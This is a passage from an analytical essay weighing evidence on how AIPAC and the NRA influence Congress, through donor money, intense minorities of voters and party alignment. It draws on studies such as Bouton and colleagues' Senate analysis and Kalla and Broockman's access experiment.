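In December 2021 AIPAC announced that it would create a PAC and a super PAC, the latter called United Democracy Project. It had avoided direct giving to stay on good terms with both parties, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AIPAC launches two PACs, moves to actively fund candidate campaigns*. Its president, Betsy Berns Korn, wrote to members that partisanship, high turnover in Congress and the rising cost of campaigns had changed Washington. These reasons are plausible, because a lobby loses relationships it has spent years building when members of Congress retire, and bundled cheques matter less as campaigns become more expensive.

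AIPAC also had a new kind of opponent in left-wing Democrats who criticised Israel and were winning primaries in safe seats, where Republicans could not beat them in November. According to The Forward's *AIPAC can't cut checks to candidates*, one aim of the new committees was to protect incumbents who faced primary challenges over their support for Israel. Howard Kohr, then AIPAC's chief executive, gave a broader reason in 2022, saying AIPAC wanted to defend its friends and "send a message to detractors".

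The PAC relies mostly on conduit giving. *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Funneled to Every Member of Congress* (Moore, 2026) explains that donors choose candidates on AIPAC's website, and that AIPAC advertises that both it and the donor get credit. Under the rules in the FEC's *Earmarked contributions forwarded by the SSF* (an SSF is a PAC attached to a parent organisation), the PAC must give the campaign the donor's name, address, occupation and employer for each gift above $200. The candidate therefore learns whom to thank and ask again, and knows that AIPAC could point the same donors towards someone else next time.

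AIPAC's *Policy & Politics* (2024), a memo published two days after the 2024 election, said more than 10,000 members had given over $53 million to candidates in this way. That averages about $5,000 each, so these donors are much richer or more committed than the typical donor to a cause. Sludge's *Here Is All the Money AIPAC Spent on the 2024 Elections* (2025) put the combined total for the PAC and super PAC at $126.9 million. JNS's *Campaign spending at pro-Israel political action committees up in 2024* reported $95.1 million, probably because it left out overheads and transfers, since Sludge's figures for gifts to candidates and the super PAC's campaigning add up to about $93 million.

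This money can also cross party lines more easily than voters can, since many states bar Republicans from voting in Democratic primaries but still let them donate to candidates in them. AIPAC became the largest source of Republican donors' money in Democratic primaries, according to Reader Supported News' *AIPAC Is the Biggest Source of Republican Donors Giving to Democratic Primaries*.

### The defeats of Bowman and Bush

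AIPAC's best-known victories came in the summer of 2024, in the Democratic primaries of Representatives Jamaal Bowman of New York and Cori Bush of Missouri. Both belonged to the "Squad", a small group of left-wing House Democrats, and were prominent critics of Israel's war in Gaza. The Intercept put AIPAC's spending on the two races at about $30 million. About $11.7 million of this was spent on Bush's race, which leaves roughly $18 million for Bowman's. Bowman lost to George Latimer by about 17 percentage points, and Bush lost to Wesley Bell by between 5 and 6.

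Both incumbents had other problems. Bowman had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, and reporters had found old blog posts entertaining conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. His challenger, Latimer, was the elected head of Westchester County, which held most of the district's voters. The district also had a large Jewish population, and many of those voters could have turned against Bowman over Israel without seeing an advertisement. Bush was under federal investigation over her campaign's spending on security, including payments to her husband. Her challenger, Bell, was the elected prosecutor of St. Louis County. Both incumbents had also voted against President Biden's infrastructure bill, which made it easy for their opponents to portray them as disloyal Democrats.

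The margins suggest that money is more likely to have decided Bush's race than Bowman's. Bush would have won if about 3 in every 100 voters had switched to her from Bell. Bowman would have needed about 9 in 100, which is a lot to attribute to advertising when his challenger was already popular.

A challenger's strength can depend partly on donor money, though. The Intercept reports that AIPAC worked to recruit candidates against both incumbents, and an established politician is more likely to give up a safe job for a risky primary if someone has promised to pay for it. AIPAC also tried and failed to find a challenger to Summer Lee, a Squad member from Pennsylvania, who won her primary easily. Money may therefore have mattered most before the campaigns began.

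The public campaigns in the two races were only partly about Israel. United Democracy Project and its allies mostly attacked candidates over whatever issues would hurt them locally, according to *How Citizens United supercharged 'Israel's lobby'*, a Responsible Statecraft review of a book critical of the lobby. This fits the donor account, in which only the donors need to care about Israel. If the lobby's power came from voter identity, it would be strange for it to avoid mentioning its own cause.

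The spending could deter other members of Congress even if it didn't decide the Bowman and Bush races. They saw two critics of Israel lose after AIPAC had spent $30 million, and few would have worked out how much Bowman's fire alarm incident contributed to his defeat.

### Mearsheimer and Walt against Lieberman

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt made the best-known academic case for the Israel lobby's power in a 2006 essay and a 2007 book, *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy*. They wanted to explain why the United States gave Israel over $3 billion a year, mostly without conditions. They argued that Israel's strategic value had fallen when the Cold War ended, and that its occupation of Palestinian territory had weakened the moral case for unconditional help. Yet American support had not fallen, and the lobby had grown stronger over the same period, so they concluded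 that the lobby was the primary cause of that support.

John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt described the "Israel lobby" as a loose coalition much wider than AIPAC, with money as only one of its methods. But their argument about money is the clearest version of the donor account. They argue that most voters don't care much about Israel, so a politician loses little by supporting it. A politician who questions that support may face a well-funded challenger, and there is no equally rich lobby on the other side to help.

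Robert Lieberman, another political scientist, attacked this reasoning in *Israel Lobby and American Politics* (2009). He argued that Mearsheimer and Walt had not shown that the activity of pro-Israel groups caused policy to favour Israel, though he did not dispute that the groups were active or that policy favoured Israel. They had concentrated on cases in which the lobby pushed hard and policy went its way. Testing whether the pushing mattered would also require studying cases in which it pushed hard and lost, and cases in which it did little and policy favoured Israel anyway. He thought their evidence on campaign money was especially weak, since research had generally found that legislators followed their party and constituents. By his figures, Bill Clinton's 1996 campaign had received just $7,000 from pro-Israel sources.

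Mearsheimer and Walt rightly objected that the $7,000 counted only gifts from PACs, while most of the money in American campaigns comes from individuals. But their own figures were not much better. They cited estimates that Jewish donors supplied between 20 and 60 percent of the private money raised by Democratic presidential candidates. These estimates include everything Jewish donors gave for any reason, and many of those donors presumably cared more about abortion or the courts. Mearsheimer and Walt acknowledged that Israel was not the donors' only motive, so the estimates don't measure pro-Israel money.

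On causation, they replied that they had discussed the lobby's defeats and that their main method was "process-tracing", which means following a decision step by step to see who influenced it. One of their examples comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. In December 1982, months after Israel invaded Lebanon, Congress was about to increase military aid to Israel by $250 million. Reagan and Shultz telephoned senators and representatives to stop the increase, but it passed "as though President Reagan and I had not even been there".

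This is good evidence that Congress would defy a president over Israel, but much weaker evidence that donor money was the reason, because members could have done the same out of conviction or fear of voters.

Mearsheimer and Walt also argued that the lobby's greatest successes leave no trace. They quoted Aaron David Miller, a former American negotiator, who said that officials avoided proposing ideas that Israel would dislike. That is probably true, but their theory is hard to test if a win, a loss and the absence of a fight can all count as signs of power. AIPAC lost in 1981, when the Senate approved the sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia by 52 votes to 48, but Mearsheimer and Walt suggested that even this might have been a strategic victory because it discouraged Reagan from picking another such fight. A defeat in 1991 is harder to reinterpret. President George H. W. Bush delayed $10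 billion in loan guarantees for Israel, AIPAC sent activists to Capitol Hill, and the Senate sided with Bush.

Lieberman suggested that Congress might simply have been following public opinion, since Americans had long sympathised with Israel. The evidence on this point favours Mearsheimer and Walt. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, 65 percent of Americans in a USA Today/Gallup poll said the United States should take neither side, but the House passed a resolution supporting Israel by 410 votes to 8.

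Lieberman was right that they had not shown that the lobby was the primary cause of American policy. The donor account needs a narrower claim, that fear of losing money changes how some members of Congress behave. Their evidence makes that claim fairly plausible, but it comes mostly from politicians' recollections.

### Who gets the money

*Funding in the Shadow of Conflict* (Küçük, 2025) examines how much money AIPAC-endorsed members of Congress received through AIPAC after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Members who had sponsored or cosponsored more pro-Israel bills received more, and so did members who faced stronger electoral competition. Küçük counted bills rather than votes because sponsoring a bill takes more effort, and because some older studies found no relationship between contributions and votes.

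The result shows that donors rewarded active supporters and helped them when they were in danger. It does not show that anybody sponsored a bill to get the money, since lobbies tend to fund legislators who already agree with them. The study also covered only endorsed members, so it cannot compare them with colleagues who received nothing. Küçük describes a Guardian analysis that did make such a comparison and found that supporters of Israel had received more than supporters of the Palestinians, but that some recipients later criticised the lobby harshly. To find out whether money changes votes, researchers would have to track the same legislators before and after they began or stopped receiving it.

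Howard Berman, a former California congressman, told Bruck about one legislator who changed his position. Sonny Callahan of Alabama had always opposed foreign aid. A wealthy AIPAC leader from his home town befriended him when he first ran for Congress in 1984. Callahan later chaired the House subcommittee that controlled foreign aid, and voted for it. Money may have contributed to the change, but so may the friendship or the chairmanship.

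AIPAC's win record is less impressive than it looks. AIPAC boasted in a 2024 memo that 98 percent of its endorsed candidates had won in the races called by then. Most were incumbents, and by The Intercept's count, 145 of the 389 candidates AIPAC funded had no primary or ran unopposed in it. The economist Dany Bahar told Michigan Public that AIPAC's win rate was about average for a single-issue group, similar to those of the NRA and Planned Parenthood, and that because AIPAC spends more, it might even be less effective for its money. Donations to safe candidates can still help a lobby get a hearing, and they make it look strong to people who don't check who the opponents were.

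### What else could explain support for Israel

Many members of Congress would have supported Israel without encouragement from donors. Berman said that in its early days AIPAC was "knocking on an unlocked door". Baird had admired Israel since childhood. In a 2014 Pew poll, 73 percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats sympathised with Israel, and the lobby faced no rich opponent at the time. A lobby in that position only has to get members who already mildly approve of its cause to sign a letter.

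Voters also matter, including evangelical Christians, many of whom support Israel for religious reasons. Lieberman pointed out that Mearsheimer and Walt left them out of their argument about elections. One evangelical-led group, Christians United for Israel, claims more members than AIPAC. For a Republican from a rural district with few Jews, these voters probably explain support for Israel better than AIPAC's donors do, which fits the identity account or the party account.

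Lieberman's simulation confirmed that Jewish voters could occasionally decide a close presidential election, and he named Florida in 2000 as an example. But many of these voters disagreed with AIPAC. In a Pew survey that Bruck cites, only 38 percent of American Jews thought the Israeli government was sincerely seeking peace, and 44 percent thought new settlements harmed Israel's security. A Democrat who wanted only their votes could have criticised the settlements at little risk. If Democrats did not criticise them, AIPAC's donors are a more likely reason than Jewish voters as a whole.

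A careless statement of the donor account, when applied to AIPAC, can easily repeat one of the oldest antisemitic beliefs, that Jews secretly control governments with their money. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights organisation, accused Mearsheimer and Walt's 2006 essay of "invoking the canards of Jewish power and Jewish control". Their essay, however, had defined the lobby by what its members did, included Christians in it and described its methods as ordinary American politics. The Democratic commentator Van Jones told NPR in 2026 that people may criticise AIPAC, but that calling it a front for a foreign government is false and revives the old charge that Jews are disloyal.

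Loose claims about donor money are usually poor evidence of its influence. The Algemeiner's *Congress Is Not 'Bought'* objects to a viral statement that AIPAC "has contributed to 94 percent of Congress", which doesn't show how much each member received or what changed as a result. The book reviewed in Responsible Statecraft counts over $1.7 billion in disclosed contributions since 2012 from nine wealthy supporters of Israel, but that total covers all of their political giving, and several of them also fund causes unrelated to Israel. The Algemeiner article overstates its own case in arguing that legal limits keep contributions too small to matter, since conduit giving and super PACs let a group deliver far more than those limits suggest.

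### The same account applied to guns

The NRA also spent more than $50 million on independent expenditures in the 2016 elections, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign finance. About $30 million went to help Donald Trump. Most of the rest went into six close Senate races, and the NRA's candidate won five of them. Much of the money came from an arm of the NRA that does not disclose its donors.

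On the donor account, a Republican senator who saw those races would hesitate to vote for gun control. But the NRA gave only about $1 million directly to candidates, a small fraction of what AIPAC's members gave through its PAC in 2024. Most members of Congress therefore had little NRA money to lose, though a senator in a close race might still have valued several million dollars' worth of advertising.

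The NRA also spent its money differently than AIPAC did against Bowman and Bush. The NRA mainly helped Republicans beat Democrats in November, which can change who sits in Congress but does little to frighten Republicans who already agree with it. This fits Chamon and Kaplan's view that the gun lobby's money helps allies win and does not convert opponents, but it fits the party account at least as well. Even the $30 million for Trump was only about 1 percent of what all sides spent on the presidential race.

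The donor account explains AIPAC better than it explains the NRA. AIPAC had few voters, donors all over the country and a goal that both parties could share. The NRA had millions of sympathisers in the right states, and by 2016 it was close to being part of the Republican campaign.

### Donors with an identity of their own

Most of AIPAC's donors, though, gain nothing material from aid to Israel. They give because they feel attached to Israel and think it is in danger, much as committed gun owners write letters because they feel their way of life is threatened. Bruck describes a belief among the wealthy businessmen who dominated AIPAC's board in the 1980s that America would have stopped Hitler if AIPAC had existed before the Second World War. A former official called this belief "a great motivator, and a great fund-raiser".

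Donations also rise and fall with the sense of threat. Küçük, drawing on earlier histories, reports that donations to AIPAC grew enormously after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, and that American Jewish support for it tended to weaken in quieter years and recover when fighting resumed. After the Hamas attack, the president of NORPAC, another pro-Israel PAC, told JNS why giving had increased: "Israel is at war. The house is on fire." Lacombe found that the NRA also invoked threats in its editorials, but usually to get readers to write to Congress rather than donate.

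Identity can therefore solve Olson's free-rider problem for donors as well as for voters, and a lobby needs far fewer donors than voters to have influence. Ten thousand AIPAC members gave candidates $53 million, and it did not matter where they lived, while the votes of the same number of gun owners spread across the country would hardly be noticed in any Senate race.

The evidence about these donors' motives is thinner than the evidence about gun owners, consisting of interviews and the timing of gifts, with nothing like Pew's survey of how much owning a gun matters to people. Some of the largest donors are also major Republican funders with wider aims. But if attachment to Israel keeps most of the money coming, AIPAC's income depends on how a fairly small group of people see themselves, and that can change. In 2014 Rabbi Jill Jacobs told Bruck that many Jews in their twenties and thirties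 thought Israel no longer represented them, and she described their attitude as "I'm certainly not going to send money."

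## Do legislators follow intense minorities of voters?

If the NRA's power comes from committed gun owners, we would expect legislators to side with them even when most constituents disagree. If it comes from donor money, these voters matter much less, and a legislator who sides with the NRA is mainly protecting her campaign funds.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, 700 favour a gun law and 300 oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 20 percent of the opponents would choose a candidate on this issue alone, a senator who supports the law gains 14 votes and loses 60. She loses 46 votes overall by taking the popular position. To break even, she would need the share of supporters who vote on the issue to rise from 2 percent to nearly 9 percent.

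A fairly small minority can win this way. With the same percentages, opponents outweigh everyone else once they make up slightly more than 9 percent of voters. At 5 percent they lose, because only 10 of them would base their vote on the law, against 19 supporters. The senator's usual margin also matters. She can give up 46 votes and keep her seat if she usually wins by 650 to 350, but not if she usually wins by 510 to 490.

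### When a senator gives way

*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) turns this arithmetic into a model of when politicians vote against their own views. A politician votes on an issue once early in her term and once late, then runs for re-election. She wants to keep her seat, but she also has her own opinion, or a party line she would rather follow. Most voters in the model don't care about the issue. The rest belong to two minorities, one on each side, who care a lot.

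The model also assumes that voters are more likely to know about recent votes than old ones. This gives the politician a reason to follow her own opinion early in the term and the stronger minority later.

In simplified form, a senator who favours gun control abandons it when k × P is greater than c. Here k is the share of gun-rights and gun-control voters who will know about a particular vote. P is the net pressure from gun-rights voters, which is their number times how strongly they feel, minus the same product for gun-control voters. The last term, c, is the number of votes the senator would sacrifice to follow her own opinion.

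In the invented example, P is 46. Suppose a quarter of the voters who care would know about an early vote, three-quarters would know about a late one, and the senator would sacrifice up to 15 votes. The table shows what she does as the number of opponents changes.

| Opponents of the gun law, per 1,000 voters | Votes lost by supporting it early | Votes lost by supporting it late | What the senator does |
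|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 10 | Supports gun laws throughout |
| 300 | 12 | 35 | Supports them early, opposes them late |
| 400 | 17 | 51 | Opposes gun laws throughout |

A legislator switches her vote only when the intense minority is of middling size. A small minority can't hurt her enough to change her vote, and a large one can hurt her at any time.

A senator has no reason to switch if they already agree with the stronger minority, are retiring, or have a safe seat. Nobody gains by switching if the minorities on the two sides are equally strong. Bouton and colleagues assumed that the two minorities are about equally strong on abortion, but that gun-rights voters outweigh gun-control voters and environmentalists outweigh voters who specifically oppose environmental rules. They therefore expected that, before elections, Democrats would move towards gun rights, Republicans would move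 towards environmental protection, and neither party would move on abortion.

### What happened in the Senate

Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so on any vote some are close to an election while others have years to go. Bouton and colleagues compared senators in the last two years of their terms with the rest. They also followed individual senators over time, in case gun votes happened to come when gun-friendly Democrats were near the end of their terms.

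The study relied on interest groups to select the votes it analyzed. For guns, it used votes on which Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights lobby, wanted senators to vote yes. One was a May 1999 vote to set aside a proposal for background checks on private sales at gun shows.

| Issue | Votes studied | Change in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15, from 1994 to 2012 | Democrats 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights; no clear change among Republicans |
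| Environment | 397, from 1971 to 2012 | Republicans 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection; no clear change among Democrats |
| Abortion | 51, from 1997 to 2012 | No clear change in either party |

Under the party account, legislators' votes should stay about the same as an election approaches. They did for Republicans on guns and for both parties on abortion, but not for Democrats on guns.

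The shift among Democrats was modest. The study's averages imply that Democrats took the pro-gun side on roughly 37 percent of gun votes, so an approaching election moved them from about a third of the time to slightly over 40 percent. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the research, counted an average of 16 Democrats in the last two years of their terms. A shift of 7 to 10 points among 16 senators is between one and two votes, which would rarely change a result and would not have made up the five votes that background checks lacked in 2013.

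But this estimate includes only the part of gun owners' influence that varies with how close a senator is to reelection. It leaves out their influence on a Democrat who votes with them for all six years of her term because her state has so many committed gun owners.

In the 2016 version, a Democratic senator in a final term before retirement had about a 19 percent chance of voting for gun rights, compared with 38 percent for one still seeking re-election. Some of this difference could reflect which senators choose to retire, but the gap still suggests that worry about re-election affected Democrats' votes throughout their terms.

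In the later study, Democrats seeking re-election moved 8 to 12 points towards gun rights as the election approached. Retiring Democrats showed no such movement, nor did those who had won their last race by more than about 42 points. Each comparison depends on only 14 senators who were retiring or had safe seats, so it could easily miss a moderate shift among them.

To test whether the size of the minority mattered, Bouton and colleagues used subscriptions to two NRA magazines, *American Rifleman* and *American Hunter*. Subscriptions averaged about 11 per 1,000 residents. Democrats switched in states with a moderate number of subscribers, but not in states with very few or very many. In the 2016 version, which counted subscribers to *American Rifleman*, the effect was absent in roughly the bottom and top fifths of the range.

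This result supports the model most specifically, because a general tendency to become cautious before elections would not obviously be strongest in states with middling subscription rates. It also suggests that a very small group can be enough to sway legislators. NRA members receive *American Rifleman* by default, so subscriptions track NRA membership more closely than gun ownership, and a middling state had about one subscription for every hundred residents.

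### Weaknesses in the gun results

Fifteen votes is a small sample, and more than half of the votes directly about guns in the 2016 version took place in July 1998 or May 1999. In several versions of the later analysis, the shift among Democrats was weakly significant: if elections made no difference, a shift at least that large would appear by chance between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The estimates that follow individual senators over time are somewhat stronger.

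Saying that only Democrats switch also overstates the difference between the parties. The estimated shift among Republicans is about 3 points towards gun rights before elections. That could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out a small change. Republicans already voted for gun rights nearly 80 percent of the time, so they had less room to move.

Individual cases can be misleading. An earlier draft of *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) gave the example of Tom Daschle, a Democrat from South Dakota, who took the pro-gun side on two of four votes in 1998, won re-election that November, and then voted against gun rights four times in 1999. His switch fits the model, but the Columbine High School shooting, in which two students murdered 13 people in April 1999, a few weeks before those votes, could explain it just as well.

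It is less of a problem for the main results, because the researchers controlled for anything that affected all senators in a given year. Senators near an election still voted differently from colleagues considering the same proposals after the same news.

Tom Harkin of Iowa is a clearer example. He voted on 11 of the gun measures and took the pro-gun side once, in 2008. That was the only one of the 11 votes held in the last two years of one of his terms.

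### Could money produce the same pattern?

Senators near an election need money as well as votes, so fundraising could cause the same shift. Gun money does arrive near elections. According to *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs*, when a school shooting happened within two months of a House election, pro-gun PACs increased their contributions by 2,820 percent and gun-safety PACs by 917 percent, mainly in closely contested districts.

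Most of the Senate results don't show whether senators were responding to voters or to donors. Retiring senators need neither votes nor donations, and senators with safe seats need little of either. Equally strong groups of donors on the two sides of the abortion debate could cancel each other out, just as groups of voters could.

Bouton and colleagues mainly argue that there was too little gun money to matter. By their figures, lobbying on guns cost only about 2 percent as much as lobbying by the finance or health industries. This argument isn't very convincing. A senator in a close race cares whether gun money could help her opponent, not whether banks spend more. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, small gifts can also accompany much larger threats. Figures for lobbying and contributions also leave out a group's own election advertising, on which the NRA spent most of its money in 2016.

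The earlier drafts have a better test. In 2013, Bouton and colleagues controlled for how much money each senator had received from gun-rights and gun-control groups. Across both parties, the shift towards gun rights before an election was 4.0 points without this control and 4.2 points with it and several others. Of the 204 senators in the 2016 version, 80 had received nothing from either side.

Donations that senators had already received therefore probably don't explain the shift. But the test can't rule out the influence of money that a senator hoped to receive later or feared an opponent would receive.

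The environmental votes are a further reason to doubt that money was the main cause. Oil companies and other industries that oppose environmental rules presumably give Republicans much more than environmental groups do. If fundraising had caused these shifts, Republicans should have moved away from environmental protection before elections, but they moved slightly towards it.

It is harder to tell which account explains the result about mid-sized minorities. A lobby might spend most in closely fought states, and those could also be the states with a middling number of gun owners. But the states with middling numbers of subscribers were not simply the closely fought ones, since the correlation between magazine subscriptions and the Republican share of the presidential vote was only 0.27, and Oregon and Vermont had many subscribers.

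The evidence favours fear of voters over fear of losing money as the reason Democrats switched. It would be stronger if the researchers had measured advertising by outside groups, or had separately analysed the 80 senators who got no money from either side.

### How legislators learn who cares

A senator can only make this calculation if she knows which voters would act on an issue. Polls are a poor guide because people can tell a pollster they feel strongly without having to do anything about it. The political scientist Seth Hill (2022) builds a theory around this problem in the book *Frustrated Majorities*.

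In Hill's theory, candidates know which side voters are on but are unsure how much they care. Voters who care a lot can show it by doing something that takes time or money, such as volunteering, contributing or speaking out. Someone who mildly favours background checks won't spend an evening writing to a senator about them. If the senator hears from 60 opponents and 14 supporters, she can infer that opponents care more, even if a poll shows 70 percent support.

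Candidates side with the minority when its votes are worth more to them than the majority's. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, Hill chose assumptions that exclude the usual explanations for why majorities lose, to show that intensity and competition for votes can defeat a majority on their own. This shows that a gun lobby could win without donor money or a 60-vote rule, but not that the real gun lobby did.

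Hill also thinks the majority's defeat can be good. If each of the 300 opponents would lose three times as much from a gun law as each of the 700 supporters would gain, rejecting it leaves the 1,000 voters better off in total. The argument depends on people's letters and donations accurately reflecting what they stand to lose.

In a review of *Frustrated Majorities*, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) doubt that candidates understand their voters well enough for the theory to work as Hill describes. Research has found that politicians often misjudge what their constituents want. One possible reason is that they judge opinion from letters and calls that are supposed to show only how strongly people feel. People also prefer writing to politicians of their own party, so a Republican senator who hears mostly from Republicans who oppose gun control may think that the whole state opposes it.

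If that is common, letters from NRA members help the group more than Hill's theory implies, because they make gun owners look more numerous as well as more committed.

Goidel and colleagues also ask how to compare actions that take different amounts of money or effort, such as a contribution and an email, and what to conclude about people who can't manage either. These questions matter for the dispute between the accounts because Hill treats contributions as one way for voters to show that they care. When a gun owner on an ordinary wage gives $100 to her senator's campaign, the gift is probably a good sign of how she will vote. A $5,000 gift from a wealthy AIPAC member in another state doesn't indicate how people in the senator's state will vote, so any influence it has comes from what the campaign can buy with it.

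### How much more active are gun-rights supporters?

Everything above depends on gun-rights supporters being more willing to act on the issue than their opponents. The size of that difference depends heavily on how it is measured. The 2013 draft of *Guns and Votes* cites an estimate by the political scientist Kristin Goss that gun-control groups had 268,000 members in 2005. The NRA had about 4 million the year before, or about 15 times as many. But Goss's estimate predates Moms Demand Action and the other groups that formed after Sandy Hook.

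The invented example, in which 60 opponents face 14 supporters, has a much wider gap than Pew's 2013 survey, in which people said whether guns were a deal-breaker for them. The example may be closer to what senators face, since saying that guns are a deal-breaker is easier than voting that way. But it could also exaggerate gun owners' power, and the one or two votes per roll call in the Senate results would be consistent with a fairly narrow gap.

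None of these comparisons holds party, age or education constant. Older people and conservatives may contact officials more about many subjects, and gun-rights supporters include many of both. If that explains the gap, being a gun owner adds little. The surveys by Lacombe and colleagues separated identity from ownership, so they came closer to isolating the effect of identity. But they measured what people said they would do, and people who say they will write to Congress may not do it.

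Higher turnout among gun owners is unlikely to explain much by itself. If the two sides in the example cared equally about the gun law, the 300 opponents would have to vote at more than twice the rate of the 700 supporters to outweigh them. Turnout in a Senate election could not plausibly differ that much between the two groups. The minority can win because its members are more likely to change their vote over the issue.

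### Fewer Democrats with a reason to switch

The Senate's party makeup has changed since the senators in these studies served. Between 1995 and 2010, according to Bouton and colleagues, only Idaho, Kansas, Mississippi, Utah and Wyoming had no Democratic senator at any point. Some Democrats represented states such as Montana and North Dakota, which had many gun owners and usually voted for Republican presidential candidates. By January 2025, Republicans held all four Senate seats in those two states.

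Democrats from such states fit the model because their party wanted gun control, but their re-election could depend on voters who didn't. As these Democrats became rarer, gun owners had fewer senators they could influence. Nearly all Democrats already voted for background checks in 2013.

Voters have also sorted themselves between the parties. Suppose 50 of the 60 voters who would punish a senator for supporting the gun law now always vote Republican. A Democratic senator wouldn't have had those 50 votes anyway, so she loses only 10 by supporting the law. If the 14 supporters are still open to persuasion, she now gains votes overall by supporting it. In practice many of them will be loyal Democrats, so she may gain little either way. Bouton and colleagues' results still hold in direction when some voters always back one party, but the effect should shrink as the number of such voters grows.

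The results therefore probably overstate how much gun owners can move Democrats today. The results also explain little about Republicans, who cast about two-thirds of the pro-gun votes in the study. A Republican who fears gun owners in every primary will vote for gun rights throughout her term, but so will one who agrees with them. The model doesn't include primaries, and comparing senators by their election dates doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of Republican.

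Retirement is a partial test, because a retiring Republican no longer has to fear a primary. In the 2013 draft, Bouton and colleagues found that retiring Democrats were significantly less likely to vote for gun rights, while retirement made no difference to Republicans. Few senators retired, and one who is leaving may still want a job or a good reputation among Republicans. But if many Republicans had been voting for gun rights because they feared gun owners, some of them should have voted differently once they had decided to leave. They didn't, which supports the party account more than the identity account.

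## What has campaign money been shown to buy?

Votes on guns are a poor test of donors' power, because many voters care about guns and gun groups give candidates fairly little. Researchers have studied campaign money across many other issues, though mostly money from companies and unions. Their findings depend on whether the money is supposed to change a legislator's vote, get the donor a meeting, decide an election, or affect who runs.

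### Votes in Congress

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether PAC contributions affected votes in Congress. About three-quarters of the estimates either showed no statistically significant effect or linked more money to less support. Two of the studies covered gun control. Contributions had a significant effect in two of three estimates in one study and in none of five in the other.

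Most of this research has trouble separating the effect of money from donors' tendency to give to politicians who already agree with them. Ansolabehere and colleagues showed how much this matters using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates House members from 0 to 100 on the votes it cares about. They first compared members while controlling for party and how each district tended to vote. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score about 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from unions with a score about 6 points lower.

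They then compared each member's scores only with her own scores at other times between 1978 and 1994. If money bought votes, her score should have risen when business gave her more. Scores rose by about a tenth of a point for each extra $60,000, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But having a Republican in the seat instead of a Democrat raised the score by more than 30 points. So money could change votes far more by changing who holds a seat than by winning over the incumbent.

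Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, predicted votes in Congress with over 90 percent accuracy from campaign finance data and the text of bills, and found that a legislator's financial backers helped to predict votes independently of party. Even predictions this accurate do not establish that contributions influence votes, because donors who are good at spotting their allies would produce the same result.

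In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies gave so little if contributions bought policies worth billions. In the 2000 elections, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues, only 60 percent of the 500 largest American companies had a PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit. Chamon and Kaplan's answer is that small gifts can accompany large threats. Ansolabehere and colleagues gave a simpler answer, that the money doesn't buy much. They think most political giving resembles giving to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each in 2000, presumably because they cared about politics.

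That description fits AIPAC's donors fairly well, but their money can still hurt a politician who opposes them. Even when a donor gives purely out of conviction, the politician will want another donation.

The averages may also hide exceptions. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by Thomas Stratmann that contributions from the sugar industry saved its subsidy in 1985. Without them, he estimated, the subsidy would have lost by 203 votes to 210 instead of winning by 267 to 146. The industry contributed $192,000, and the policy was worth about $1 billion a year to it. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that returns like this are common, since other industries would quickly copy the strategy. Few voters follow sugar policy, so a legislator risks little by siding with the producers. If money matters most where voters aren't paying attention, it should matter more for aid to Israel than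 for gun control.

### What close elections show

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked at share prices instead of votes, in a study they summarise in a brief for the Cato Institute. The winner of a nearly tied race is close to random, so companies that gave only to the winner should otherwise resemble companies that gave only to the loser. If politicians repay their donors, investors should expect the winners' donors to do better, and those companies' share prices should rise relative to the others' in the days after the election.

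Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study with data on 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010, which counted a race as close if it came within five percent of a tie. When a company's candidate won, the company's share price rose by an average of 0.05 percent, which could easily be chance. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.3 percent.

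This is weaker evidence against the donor account than it seems. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion, so 0.3 percent of its value would be about $3 million, and the median company gave $3,750 in an election cycle. The study suggests that contributions matter little to the fortunes of large companies, but they could still return far more than they cost.

Close races also leave out most of the powerful committee chairs, who tend to win easily. To partly address this, the researchers used betting odds from 119 Senate races to test whether a company's shares rose when its candidate became more likely to win. They again found no clear effect.

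Other studies of close elections have found large effects. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) looked at special elections, which fill a single vacant seat, and found that companies that had backed the winner outperformed those that had backed the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their value. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin 2016) found that politically influential companies won more and larger government contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight.

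These results could all be right. Officials can probably steer a contract to one company without attracting much notice. A single-issue lobby usually wants a law, a budget or a public position, which requires many politicians to agree and is harder to give as a favour.

### Meetings

The evidence that money buys access is much stronger, because it includes an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked each of 191 House members' offices to meet about a dozen local people. The group chose at random which offices to tell that these people were campaign donors, as Kalla and Broockman describe in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

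All of them really were donors and lived near the office being emailed. Emails to 64 offices called them "local campaign donors", while emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise essentially the same, asking for the member of Congress or, failing that, a senior aide.

| Most senior person the group could meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
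|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior aide or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
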